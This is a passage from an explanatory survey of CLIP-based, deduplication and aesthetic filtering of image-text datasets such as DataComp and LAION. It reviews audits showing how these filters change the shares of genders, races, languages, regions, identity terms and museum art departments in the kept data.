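The last row is the recipe that DataComp applied to all 12.8 billion pairs to produce DataComp-1B. To be kept, a pair needed a CLIP score in the top 30%, an image that fell into a cluster with ImageNet pictures, and an English caption that wasn't too short. The clusters also came from CLIP's image vectors, so the selection depended on CLIP twice.

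Of the 3.8 billion pairs in the top 30%, about 1.4 billion passed the other checks. Those checks could remove a photograph with an excellent caption and a high CLIP score because the caption was in Portuguese or the picture showed something unlike any ImageNet category.

At the smallest scale, the recipe did worse than filtering by CLIP score alone (3.9% against 5.1% on ImageNet), probably because only 1.4 million pairs remained after filtering.

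Gadre and colleagues trained on CommonPool pairs selected with LAION's English rule, and separately on the same number of pairs from LAION-2B-en. ImageNet accuracy was 55.3% with the CommonPool pairs and 55.7% with the LAION pairs. This suggests that auditors can use CommonPool, whose rejected pairs are available, as a reasonable stand-in for the candidates that LAION didn't save, though CommonPool's safety filters had already removed some material.

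### Why a better classifier can be a worse filter

Fang and colleagues found that a more accurate successor to CLIP does not necessarily make a better filter, so developers can't count on getting steadily better data by using each new model to filter the training data for the next.

*Data Filtering Networks* uses its title term for any neural network used to select training data. The paper took CLIP-type models with a wide range of ImageNet accuracies, filtered the same pool of 128 million image-text pairs with each one, and trained a new model on each filtered set. The filter's accuracy didn't predict the new model's accuracy. One filter with 30% lower ImageNet accuracy than OpenAI's CLIP selected equally good data.

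How well the filter worked depended on the data it was trained on. Fang and colleagues started with 10 million training pairs from Conceptual 12M, a fairly clean public dataset, and gradually replaced them with unfiltered pairs from Common Crawl. As the unfiltered share rose, the network's accuracy on ImageNet declined slowly, but its performance as a filter fell sharply almost immediately, and the data it selected was soon only slightly better than unfiltered data.

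A likely explanation is that CLIP's training raises the similarity of every image-text pair in its data, including a photograph of a bicycle paired with the text "IMG_2187.jpg". A network trained on many such pairs can learn to give them high scores, so a filter that uses it may keep pairs it should remove. This is less of a problem for classification, which only requires ranking a list of sensible labels for one picture.

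Of the filters tested that look only at the image, the best was a classifier trained to tell ImageNet pictures from random web pictures. A model trained on the images it kept reached 26.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 17.6% without filtering. Filtering instead with a small CLIP model trained on Conceptual 12M gave 28.9%.

Data Filtering Networks trained its strongest filter on 357 million image-text pairs whose captions people had checked, then on the training sets of ImageNet, COCO and Flickr30k. The filter kept the top 15% of CommonPool, half the share that DataComp's CLIP filter kept. A model trained on the result reached 81.4% on ImageNet, 2.2 points higher than one trained on DataComp-1B, but its average over the 38 tests was only 0.6 points higher.

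Outsiders can't inspect those 357 million pairs, so this filter is as hard to explain as one based on OpenAI's CLIP. Fang and colleagues also trained a filter entirely on public datasets. At DataComp's largest scale, a model trained on the data it selected scored 77.0% on ImageNet, against 76.4% with data selected by OpenAI's model. Curators therefore lose little accuracy by choosing a filter that others can examine. If an auditor finds that such a filter rejects a certain object, they can search its training data for that object.

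### Accuracy gains and the meaning of quality

Filtering improves benchmark accuracy. With the same model and training budget at DataComp's largest scale, ImageNet accuracy was 72.3% with no filter, 75.5% with LAION's English rule and 79.2% with DataComp-1B. The average over all 38 tests rose from 62.1% to 63.6% and 66.3%, respectively. Selecting images at random didn't help, since smaller random subsets always did worse than larger ones. A model trained on DataComp-1B also slightly outperformed a larger model that had been trained on LAION-2B-en with nine times as much computation.

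The plain CLIP score has been hard to beat with simple alternatives. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) used CLIP's vectors to estimate how informative each caption is, then selected image-caption pairs using that estimate. At DataComp's smallest scale, this gave much better ImageNet results than no filtering, but not better than filtering by CLIP score.

Hong and colleagues object to calling the pairs that a filter keeps "high-quality", because curators choose the filter for raising scores on certain tests. On this view, quality depends on what the curators want the model to do and isn't a property of the pair itself. As a precedent, they cite a study of text filters. It found that the filter for GPT-3, an earlier language model, was more likely to accept writing from larger schools in wealthier and more urban areas.

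DataComp's own results support this objection. Requiring an ImageNet category name in the caption raised ImageNet accuracy by 10 points and lowered the retrieval score by almost 7. At the largest scale, LAION's English rule gave a better retrieval score than DataComp-1B (62.0% against 60.8%), despite its lower ImageNet accuracy. A developer building an image search engine could reasonably prefer LAION's selection.

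Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to optimize for dataset quality directly, so they rely on "weak proxies" such as how well an image matches its text.

The accuracy gains are real despite the objection, and a pair like the bicycle image captioned with a file name is poor training data for almost any purpose. The objection applies mainly to images whose captions are accurate but score low. Whether losing those images matters depends on who needs the model to recognize what they show. Hong and colleagues found that pass rates differ between groups of people and between regions.

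CLIP's developers wrote in its documentation that any deployed use was out of scope. Hong et al. and Birhane et al. both argue that using CLIP to build training sets goes against that advice. Image generators with millions of users have since been trained on the resulting datasets.

### Removing near-duplicate images

Curators may also remove pictures that are too similar to others. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues studied the effect of SemDeDup, a method that looks for semantic duplicates. These include exact copies and pictures with nearly the same content, such as photographs of one object from different angles.

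SemDeDup turns every image into a vector with a model such as CLIP. Comparing every pair of images in LAION-400M would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ comparisons, so it first sorts the images into 50,000 clusters and compares only those in the same cluster. If the clusters were equal in size, this would reduce the number of comparisons to about 3 × 10¹². Within each group of near-duplicates, SemDeDup keeps the image farthest from the center of the cluster and deletes the rest.

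Unlike CLIP filtering, deduplication always leaves at least one image from each set of near-duplicates, but it can change how often different demographic groups appear. Slyman and colleagues therefore wrote a variant, FairDeDup, that changes only which image it keeps. They listed 110 descriptions that combine age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. Within each cluster, the program tracks how closely the images kept so far match each description. From the next set of near-duplicates, it keeps the image closest to the description with the weakest match. For example, if it has kept few images of older women in a cluster of doctors, it would next keep the image that best fits "older woman".

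They trained one model on all of LAION-400M that they could still download, and others on the halves that the two methods kept. They tested how well each model recognized 52 occupations and similar roles. Each gap below is the difference, in percentage points, between a model's accuracy on two groups.

| Measure | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, right label among top five | 89.9% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
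| Gender gap, average | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Gender gap, largest | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Skin tone gap, average | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Skin tone gap, largest | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Gap between middle-aged and younger, average | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Gap between middle-aged and older, average | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |

Removing half the data with SemDeDup hardly affected ImageNet accuracy but widened the gender gap. FairDeDup narrowed most gaps compared with SemDeDup, but it widened the average gap between middle-aged and younger people. Some of the differences are small enough that another training run might reverse them.

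Slyman and colleagues also ran both methods on a smaller collection with labels for the people shown. Images of people outside the largest gender group made up 32.9% of the collection before deduplication, 31.9% after SemDeDup and 32.3% after FairDeDup. The shift was consistent over ten runs but modest for methods that delete so many images.

FairDeDup can't correct an imbalance between clusters. If it puts male dancers in one cluster and female dancers in another, it processes them separately and doesn't balance one group against the other. It also uses CLIP to determine which pictures fit a description such as "older woman", so any group that CLIP recognizes poorly may benefit less.

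## Measuring who and what a CLIP filter removes

A filter that keeps the 30% of CommonPool with the highest CLIP scores discards the other 70%. If CLIP gives some subjects or languages lower scores than others, the discarded pairs will differ from those kept. Hong and colleagues measured this difference by comparing CommonPool before and after CLIP filtering. They knew of no earlier audit to do this at scale for image-text data.

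### Pass rates and shares

Hong and colleagues audited DataComp's smallest pool, which has 12.8 million pairs. They applied DataComp's top-30% rule with the larger CLIP model, leaving 3.84 million pairs. They then sorted pairs into groups and calculated each group's pass rate, the share of its pairs that the filter kept.

A group's share of the dataset changes with its pass rate:

share after filtering = share before × (group's pass rate ÷ overall pass rate)

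The overall pass rate is 30%, so a group that makes up 10% of the pool and has a pass rate of 15% will make up 5% of the filtered set.

Exclusion amplification occurs only when a group is already rare in the pool and passes the filter at a lower rate than more common groups. If a common group has a low pass rate, filtering makes the dataset more even.

Other researchers can repeat much of this audit with few resources, because Hong and colleagues released their code and only the face analysis requires the images.

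### Guessing what CommonPool doesn't record

CommonPool has no information about who appears in a picture or where it comes from, so Hong and colleagues guessed these attributes in seven ways.

| Method | How it assigns a group | Pairs examined | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity keywords | Search captions for words such as "woman", "Muslim" or "lesbian" | Captions in the pool | Most captions don't mention identity |
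| Face analysis | Amazon's Rekognition software estimates gender and age | About 11,000 images with one detected face | Only two genders, and error rates that differ between groups |
| Nearest neighbors | Find the most similar faces in a labeled collection, using CLIP vectors | The same images | Labels reflect CLIP's own associations |
| Language | The langdetect program guesses the caption's language | 100,000 | Unreliable for short captions |
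| Country domain | Read the end of the web address, such as .jp | 12.8 million | Many sites use .com |
| Server location | Look up the country of the site's server | About 770,000 | Sites often use servers abroad |
| Site category | Cloudflare, an internet services company, classifies the website | About 400,000 | Some categories are broad or confusing |

Keywords need checking by hand. Hong and colleagues took their list from an earlier audit of a text dataset, but dropped "black" and "white" after finding that captions with these words mostly described clothes.

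The nearest-neighbor method uses the Chicago Face Database, which has photographs of 597 people who reported their own gender and race. The method crops a CommonPool image to the face and turns it into a CLIP vector. It then finds the seven closest faces in the database for gender and the five closest for race, and assigns the most common label in each group. For gender, Hong and colleagues kept only the 5,514 faces whose seven neighbors all had the same label.

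On 160 faces held out from the database, the method got the gender right every time and the race right 90.6% of the time, but only 65% of the time for Latina women. On CommonPool images, its gender labels matched Rekognition's in 95.4% of cases. Its race labels on those images have no similar check, so they are less certain.

Hong and colleagues tried an eighth method, identifying English dialects with a model trained on tweets, but couldn't make sense of its predictions for alt-text.

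### Faces by gender, age and race

Images with faces that Rekognition labeled male outnumbered those with faces it labeled female by 42.1% in the pool and by 63.9% after filtering. Filtering widened an existing gap, which is a clear case of exclusion amplification.

Those two percentages give the ratio of the pass rates. For every 1,000 female-imputed images, there were 1,421 male-imputed ones before filtering and 1,639 after, so male-imputed images passed about 1.15 times as often (1,639 / 1,421). Hong and colleagues also report that the pass rates were about 3.8 percentage points apart. Together, the ratio and the gap imply pass rates of roughly 29% for male-imputed images and 25% for female-imputed ones.

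The nearest-neighbor method gave a similar result. The filter kept 847 of 3,070 male-imputed images (27.6%) and 608 of 2,444 female-imputed ones (24.9%). The 2.7-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 2.3 points, so the true gap could be very small or as large as five points. Because both methods used the same images, their agreement is evidence that the labels are sound, but not that another sample would show the same gap.

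The gender with the higher pass rate changes with age. Female-imputed images were both more common and more likely to pass among the youngest people, while male-imputed images were at older ages. The filter thus removed a larger share of the images of younger men and older women, and an audit that looked only at gender would have missed the higher removal rate for younger men.

The results for race don't follow the same pattern. The filter removed Asian-imputed images most often, then White, then Latino, then Black. Black-imputed men had a pass rate of 35%, and Black-imputed women 29%. The filter didn't simply favor common groups, because 66.8% of the faces were White by the nearest-neighbor method, yet White-imputed images didn't have the highest pass rate.

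Asian-imputed faces fit the pattern of exclusion amplification, but Black- and Latino-imputed faces don't, because their share of the dataset grew relative to White-imputed faces. This doesn't mean the filter treats Black people well, because a pass rate only counts pictures and doesn't measure whether the remaining captions are accurate or respectful.

### Words for identity in captions

Captions with "homosexual", "lesbian", "transgender", "gay" or "bisexual" passed the filter much less often than captions with other identity words. For comparison, captions with "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time.

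That 61% is about twice the overall pass rate, but the comparison is misleading because the keywords are mostly English, and English captions pass more often than others regardless of what they describe. An auditor should compare the pass rates for identity words with one another, or with the rate for English captions in general.

CLIP has no rule against these words. One possible reason for the low scores is that a photograph can show that someone is a woman more easily than that someone is bisexual. Many of the captions may also come from news stories or political debates, where the text often adds information instead of describing the picture. Whatever the reason, a model trained on the filtered set has fewer pictures from which to learn what these words refer to.

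The total loss could be larger than the pass rates indicate, because Hong and colleagues' audit doesn't count captions that DataComp's text filter had already removed as toxic. They cite research showing that such filters often flag text about LGBTQ+ people.

Hong and colleagues also took every common word that appeared in at least 100 captions mentioning men or women, and compared how often it passed the filter in each context. "Queen", "girl" and "valentines" passed more often alongside words for women, and "technology", "career" and "person" alongside words for men. They conclude that the filter favors stereotypical matches between text and image.

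The evidence for this is suggestive, but weaker than the evidence on sexual orientation. The plot shows the 20 largest differences in each direction, and a comparison of many words will produce some large differences by chance. "Texas" and "comfortable" also did better with men, and neither fits an obvious stereotype.

Results for combinations of identities are even less certain. Captions that mentioned Asian or Latino people passed more often when they also mentioned women, and captions with the word "European" passed more often when they also mentioned men. But the audit included any combination with at least ten captions, and if five of ten captions pass, the 95% margin of error for the pass rate is about 31 percentage points.

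### English captions and Western websites

English made up 35.5% of the captions in the sample, almost exactly its share of WebLI-100B. 48% of English captions passed the filter, the highest rate of any common language. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese came next, all of which use the same alphabet as English and share many words with it.

By the formula above, English's share after filtering is 35.5% × 0.48 / 0.30, or about 57%. Of every 1,000 pairs in the pool, 300 pass, and about 170 of those are English. The other 130 come from the 645 non-English pairs, a pass rate of about 20%, so English pairs are about 2.4 times as likely to pass.

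Rarer languages generally had lower pass rates, and this relationship was statistically significant across languages with at least 100 captions in the sample. Some of the differences may come from langdetect, which can mistake a short English product name for Catalan or Dutch. Such mistakes would raise the apparent pass rates of those languages.

These figures describe CLIP filtering alone. The recipe for DataComp-1B also required an English caption, so almost no captions in other languages should pass, except those the language detector mislabeled as English.

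Pass rates show a similar skew by location. Among web domains with at least 10,000 pairs, the country domains with the highest pass rates were mainly Western and those with the lowest were mainly non-Western. Grouping the pairs by server location showed the same pattern. A large majority of the pairs came from servers in the United States, but this may be an overestimate because large sites often respond from a server near whoever makes the request.

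The filter also favored news sites from the United States and Britain over those from other countries. Pairs from the *New York Times* passed much more often than average.

### The websites that pass most often

Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any category, 20 percentage points above the next one. They rely on customers finding pictures through text searches, so they have good reason to describe each picture plainly. Many of the individual sites with the highest pass rates were stock photo sites or online shops.

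This matters for copyright because the filter favors images that a stock photo site sells. Hong and colleagues found some of the site's thumbnails in the data without watermarks, and they know of no license that allows DataComp to distribute them. Another site near the top was Teachers Pay Teachers, where teachers sell worksheets to one another. The filter gives such material a larger share of the training data than it had in the pool, which Hong and colleagues think could matter in lawsuits over how much a copyrighted source contributed to a model.

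Pinterest and WordPress supply many pairs to LAION's datasets, but neither was among the sites with the highest pass rates. The news category had a below-average pass rate, even though the well-known news sites that Hong and colleagues examined separately were above average. The category probably includes many small sites that write less careful alt-text.

Newer images passed the filter slightly more often than older ones, judging by when the Internet Archive first recorded their addresses. The archive had a date for only 22.7% of the addresses checked.

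### Explicit material that survived both filters

DataComp's safety filters should have removed sexually explicit pairs before CLIP filtering. Hong and colleagues checked this using the roughly 400,000 pairs whose websites Cloudflare had classified. They found 4,104 pairs from sites in categories such as pornography, nudity, extremism and violence, and 1,038 of these also passed the CLIP filter.

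A pair from such a site may be harmless, so the researchers read the captions. They found 211 sexually explicit captions, 11 of which had passed both filters. Five explicit captions included words such as "teen" or "schoolgirl", and the researchers chose not to open the images.

The CLIP filter removed 95% of the explicit captions, compared with 70% of all pairs. It may therefore have reduced this material more than removing the same number of pairs at random would, although CLIP's developers didn't design it to detect such content. Hong and colleagues estimate that the full CommonPool has between 6.3 and 7.2 million pairs with explicit text, and that 250,000 to 450,000 of them would still pass the filter.

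They call these ranges 95% confidence intervals, but each extends only about one standard error on either side of the estimate, which corresponds to 68% confidence. Recalculating from the counts of 211 and 11 captions gives 95% intervals of roughly 5.9 to 7.7 million and 180,000 to 630,000. The uncertainty is probably greater still, because many of the captions may come from the same few websites.

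The true totals are probably higher than the central estimates, because Hong and colleagues read only English captions from sites Cloudflare had flagged and didn't look at any images. They suggest removing every pair from flagged sites, which would be easy but would miss explicit material on other sites.

### What could explain the gaps

The filter removed these groups at different rates, at least as the imputation methods define them. It's less certain that the people shown or their countries caused the differences.

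#### Wrong labels

Random labeling errors make gaps look smaller. Suppose two groups of equal size have true pass rates of 30% and 20%, and the software mislabels 10% of each group as the other. The measured rates will be 29% and 21%, so the 10-point gap will look like 8 points.

Errors that aren't random can create a gap or widen one. This is a particular concern for the nearest-neighbor method, which uses the same CLIP model as the filter. If CLIP represents some faces poorly, it may both mislabel them and give their captions low scores. Hong and colleagues say the method reveals how CLIP groups people internally, not who they are. That is useful for auditing a CLIP filter, but it doesn't measure the pass rate for people who identify as Asian or Black.

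#### Better captions on some sites

A group may have a high pass rate because its pictures come from websites with good alt-text. Suppose the filter keeps 60% of stock photos and 25% of everything else, regardless of who is in the picture. If 20% of one group's pictures are stock photos and only 10% of another's are, their pass rates will be 32% and 28.5%. This 3.5-point gap is about as large as the one between male- and female-imputed faces.

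Hong and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave the cause to later work. An auditor could start by comparing groups within a single website or site category. A more direct test would be to have people write equally accurate captions for pictures of different groups, then compare the CLIP scores. If the gap remained, caption quality couldn't explain it.

The remedy depends on why the filter removes more images of some groups. If poor captions are the cause, better captions would recover many of the images. If CLIP scores accurate captions lower for those groups, curators need a different filter or threshold. Either cause leaves fewer pictures of those groups in the training data.

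#### Language

When Hong and colleagues repeated the regional analysis with English captions only, the differences between Western and non-Western sites became much smaller and, for some measures, disappeared. Some non-Western regions had high pass rates. Much of the geographic gap therefore comes from the filter's preference for English. A curator who wants more pictures from Thailand might gain more from a filter that handles Thai than from one that favors Thai websites with English captions.

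#### CLIP's own training data

A filter may also favor examples that resemble its own training data. That would explain why common groups often pass more easily, but Hong and colleagues can't confirm it without CLIP's unreleased training data. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* warns that a model selecting its own training data similarly tends to choose examples that confirm what it has already learned. The paper suggests that filtering different subgroups by different amounts could help preserve diversity.

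### Whether the results apply to LAION

Hong and colleagues say their findings may extend to LAION's datasets. This is reasonable for the English part of LAION-5B, although its curators used a smaller CLIP model and a different threshold. The English-only analysis, which found smaller regional gaps, is the best guide to that part.

Schuhmann and colleagues used a multilingual version of CLIP to filter LAION-5B's captions in languages other than English, so CommonPool's 20% pass rate for non-English text can't be applied to LAION. This also weakens Hong and colleagues' argument that filtering with an English-trained CLIP gave Western languages too large a share of the multilingual subset.

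Without LAION's rejected pairs, a rough alternative is to compare the languages in its multilingual subset with those in WebLI-100B. The WebLI figures below are recalculated without English.

| Language | Share of non-English WebLI-100B | Share of LAION's multilingual subset |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 13.6% | Below 6.3% |
| Spanish | 12.7% | 6.6% |
| Russian | 10.8% | 10.6% |
| Chinese | 5.4% | 6.3% |

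Spanish has about half the share in LAION that it has in WebLI, while Chinese has slightly more, so these numbers don't show a simple preference for Western languages. Japanese is poorly represented in LAION, but this may be partly because of the dataset's minimum caption length. The two datasets also came from different crawls and used different methods of language identification, and 1.27 billion LAION pairs with no clear language are in a separate subset. The comparison shows that Hong and colleagues' explanation doesn't fit LAION well, but it can't show how the multilingual filter treated each language.

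A multilingual model can have its own biases. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) tested several multilingual CLIP models for stereotypes about gender and race, such as associating a group with crime. The models showed more gender bias than English-only models, even on English text, and the increase was larger in every other language tested. The study didn't use the models as filters, so its results are a reason to audit them but don't show what they would remove.

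*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) examined the data that remains after filtering. Its software labeled about 42% of the people in LAION-400M as men and 35% as women, with the rest unclear or in other categories. Men also outnumber women in CommonPool. The software labeled about 28% of people as White, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, but couldn't assign a race or ethnicity to more than half. Because these counts exclude the rejected pairs, they can't show whether the crawl or the filter caused the imbalances, so they don't replicate the pass-rate audit.

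### What audits of text filters found

Researchers had already found similar problems in text filters, and some of their methods avoid weaknesses in the CLIP audit. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited C4, a large set of English web pages whose makers had removed every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. They found that pages mentioning sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. Hong and colleagues later used the identity keywords from this audit.

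The two audits may have found the same pattern for different reasons. The word list removes pages that contain particular words, such as "sex", while CLIP has no such list. In a sample of removed pages, Dodge and colleagues judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sampled pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but many were removed by mistake.

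The word list also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. These differences are much larger than those Hong and colleagues found between groups of faces. However, Dodge and colleagues identified dialects with the same tweet-trained model that proved unusable for alt-text. The model may work better on full web pages, but the exact percentages depend on its accuracy.

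Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) did more to separate possible causes in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, the study that found GPT-3's quality filter favored writing from wealthier, more urban areas. They rebuilt the filter, ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers, and used regression to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Rural schools scored lower even after accounting for home values and education.

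Each effect was modest. A doubling of local home values was associated with a quality score only one percentage point higher, and all the factors together explained about 14% of the variation between schools. The filter's scores were also largely unrelated to factual accuracy, since articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) reduced the need for guessing by using what website owners wrote about themselves. They collected 10.3 million sites with an "about" page, extracted the owners' stated occupations and locations, and ran ten text filters on another page from each site. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, although all the pages had already passed a check for English.

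Part of this difference came from subject matter, because 29.2% of the East Asian sites belonged to an industrial category that filters tend to score low. But Asia still had the lowest scores on every language filter after Lucy and colleagues accounted for topic and page length. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and others had product or place names that the software mistook for another language. This supports the finding that filters disadvantage non-Western material and shows that writing in English doesn't always help. A country's wealth, however, was not significantly related to its filter scores.

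The audits' findings on occupation differ. Lucy and colleagues found that quality filters removed more pages by people in less prestigious jobs. In CommonPool, Hong and colleagues found that captions mentioning prestigious or well-paid jobs passed slightly less often, but they consider the effect too small to interpret. They also measured something different, the jobs mentioned in captions rather than the jobs of the people who wrote them.

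The effect on gender depends on the type of filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven text filters on English pages from Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of men and women each one removed. They identified people by matching names to Wikidata, a public database, instead of guessing gender from the text. One list of offensive words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A quality filter trained to prefer pages popular on Reddit removed 33.1% of mentions of Western women and 44.6% of mentions of Western men. A curator who combines a safety filter with a quality filter therefore can't predict the overall effect by auditing only one of them, and has to measure pass rates after each step.

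## How aesthetic scoring selects images, and whose taste it learned

People who build image generators want training pictures that look good as well as match their captions, so many of them apply another filter after CLIP filtering. An aesthetic score is a model's prediction of how much people would like an image, and curators drop every image that scores below a chosen cut-off. One widely used model, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, predicts the ratings people gave when asked how much they liked an image on a scale from 1 to 10 (Schuhmann, 2022, *LAION-Aesthetics*).

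### From a CLIP vector to a rating

The predictor's only input is the vector that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 CLIP model produces for an image. It uses neither the pixels nor the alt-text. The score is a weighted sum of the vector's entries:

score = w · x + b

where x is the CLIP vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the scores come close to people's ratings. The network has several layers, but each layer is linear, so together they reduce to this one formula.

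Suppose the vectors had only two entries, with w = (2, 1) and b = 4. An image with the vector (0.6, 0.8) would score 1.2 + 0.8 + 4 = 6, and one with (0.8, −0.6) would score 1.6 − 0.6 + 4 = 5. Two images with the same CLIP vector get the same score, so the score can depend only on what CLIP represents.

A model like this is easy to make. The developer RiversHaveWings (2021) had already described, in a Twitter thread, fitting a linear regression from CLIP vectors to ratings from a photography contest and using it to make generated images more attractive. LAION's first predictor learned from only about 5,000 rated images. Most later work uses the second version, which learned from far more.

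### The cut-offs and the generators that used them

Schuhmann ran the second version on LAION-5B's 2.37 billion English pairs and published six overlapping subsets. The shares below are calculated from his counts.

| Lowest score | Pairs | Share of English pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 4.75 | 939 million | 40% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.25 | 3 million | 0.13% |
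| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.026% |

Raising the cut-off from 5 to 6 removes 98% of the remaining pairs. All of these pairs had already passed LAION's CLIP filter.

Stable Diffusion used the lower cut-offs. CompVis, the research group that developed the generator, reports in its *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* that it trained the first checkpoint on LAION's English pairs without an aesthetic filter. It then continued training on images that scored above 5 to produce later checkpoints. For version 1-4, about 63% of the training steps used images selected this way. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2 from scratch on images that scored at least 4.5. Buschek and Thorp report that Midjourney, a commercial generator, used the 5-and-above subset for fine-tuning.

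It's harder to tell what newer generators use. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, note that the description of a 2024 Stable Diffusion model mentions only synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data". They also found that researchers often use the 6.5 subset to fine-tune generators and test new methods. Some measure a generator's quality by the share of its pictures that score above 6.5.

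Taylor and colleagues therefore chose 6.5 as the main cut-off for their audit. Their results describe a small, popular subset well, but the filters behind the early Stable Diffusion models were much less strict.

### Which captions reach 6.5

Taylor and colleagues compared captions in the 4.5 subset with those in the 6.5 subset, using pointwise mutual information (PMI). PMI measures whether two things occur together more often than they would by chance:

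PMI(word, kept) = log [ P(word and kept) / (P(word) × P(kept)) ]

In the 4.5 subset, P(word) is the share of pairs whose caption contains the word, P(kept) is the share that score at least 6.5, and P(word and kept) is the share that meet both conditions. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by P(word) gives the word's pass rate divided by the overall pass rate. A PMI of 0 therefore means that pairs with the word pass at the average rate, and a negative PMI means that they pass less often.

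About 52 in every 100,000 images that score at least 4.5 also score at least 6.5. If the rate were 104 in 100,000 for images whose captions contain a certain word, it would be twice the overall rate, and the word's PMI would be 0.69, using natural logarithms. If the rate were 26 in 100,000, the PMI would be −0.69.

Of the identity terms tested, those for women had the highest PMI with an aesthetic score of at least 6.5. Images were more likely than average to reach 6.5 if their captions mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians, and less likely if they mentioned men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims. Images with "Asian" or "African" in their captions were more likely to reach 6.5 than those with "European", "Caucasian" or "Latino".

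Words with the same PMI can have very different numbers of images left. "White" and "Latino" both had a PMI of −0.95, but the 6.5 subset has 9,617 captions with "white" and only 26 with "Latino" or its variants. It has 15,706 captions with "woman" or "women", 102 with "gay", 20 with "lesbian", 9 with "transgender", 2 with "bisexual" and none with "non-binary". The smallest counts are too low for a precise PMI, and a model could learn little about those words from this subset.

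Hong and colleagues found that CLIP filtering also removed more captions with LGBTQ+ terms, so a dataset that goes through both filters could lose some of these captions at each step. The two filters may affect women in opposite ways. CLIP filtering removed a somewhat larger share of faces that software labeled female, while aesthetic filtering favored captions that mention women.

Keywords are a poor guide to who is in a picture, as in the CLIP audit, where "white" mostly described clothes. "African" may describe an elephant and "Buddhist" a temple, both common subjects of travel photography, which tends to score well. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the result for European people is also low because captions rarely mention that someone is white. Van Miltenburg found the same habit in Flickr30k. The caption results don't show that the predictor scores pictures of Asian or African people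 higher, nor do they support the idea that it simply favors Europeans.

The source of an image may also matter. The 25 largest domains supply about 36% of the 4.5 subset and 52% of the 6.5 subset. In the 4.5 subset, they are mainly shops, stock photo sites and web hosts. In the 6.5 subset, about half of them are different, and most of the new ones are sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt, SmugMug and 500px. If photographers on those sites upload more portraits of women than of men, that alone could produce part of the gender gap.

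These sites also show that passing a filter can be a disadvantage. Taylor and colleagues note that independent artists, who have lost work to image generators, are over-represented in data used to improve those generators.

### Museum art and the preference for flat pictures

Taylor and colleagues also scored 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and only 177 reached 6.5. The table shows 11 of the museum's 19 departments.

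| Department | Images | Median score | At least 6 | At least 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 | 13 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
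| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Ancient West Asian Art | 6,093 | 4.41 | 1 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor reproduces an "imperial gaze", the practice of judging all art by white Western taste. As evidence, they list African, Oceanian, Native American, Islamic, Egyptian and West Asian art as having no images at an aesthetic score of 6.5.

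Greek and Roman art, which Western critics have admired for centuries, also has no image at 6.5, and its median score is the lowest in the museum. This suggests the type of object matters a lot. All 177 top images show flat works: 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolors, 15 photographs and a few others. Photographs of statues, vases and armor rarely score well, wherever the objects come from.

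In European sculpture and decorative arts, 12 of 37,709 images reached 6, and the median score is almost the same as for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. At that rate, about two of the 6,191 images from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania would reach 6, and the chance of none doing so would be about 14%. The fact that none did isn't good evidence that the predictor scores those objects lower than similar European ones.

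The preference for flat pictures doesn't fully explain which images score highest. The Asian Art department has 60 images at 6.5, which is also the number of Japanese woodblock prints, so they are probably the same images. Two artists, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the top images. The department also holds many Chinese and Indian paintings that are just as flat, but apparently none of them reached 6.5. Taylor and colleagues connect the success of Japanese prints to a long Western fascination with them. A fairer test of the cultural explanation would compare flat works from different cultures, such as Chinese and European landscapes. This would be easy because the museum's records list each object's culture and medium.

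The medians also show roughly how the generators' cut-offs would affect the collection. A cut-off of 5 would remove more than half of the images in each of 15 of the 19 departments, including most of the non-Western ones. A cut-off of 4.5 would do so only in Ancient West Asian art and in Greek and Roman art. A developer who wants a generator to draw masks or statues has good reason to worry about the higher cut-off, whether the low scores are due to the culture or the type of object. If they are mostly due to the type of object, the developer could rank statues only against other statues and keep the highest-scoring ones.

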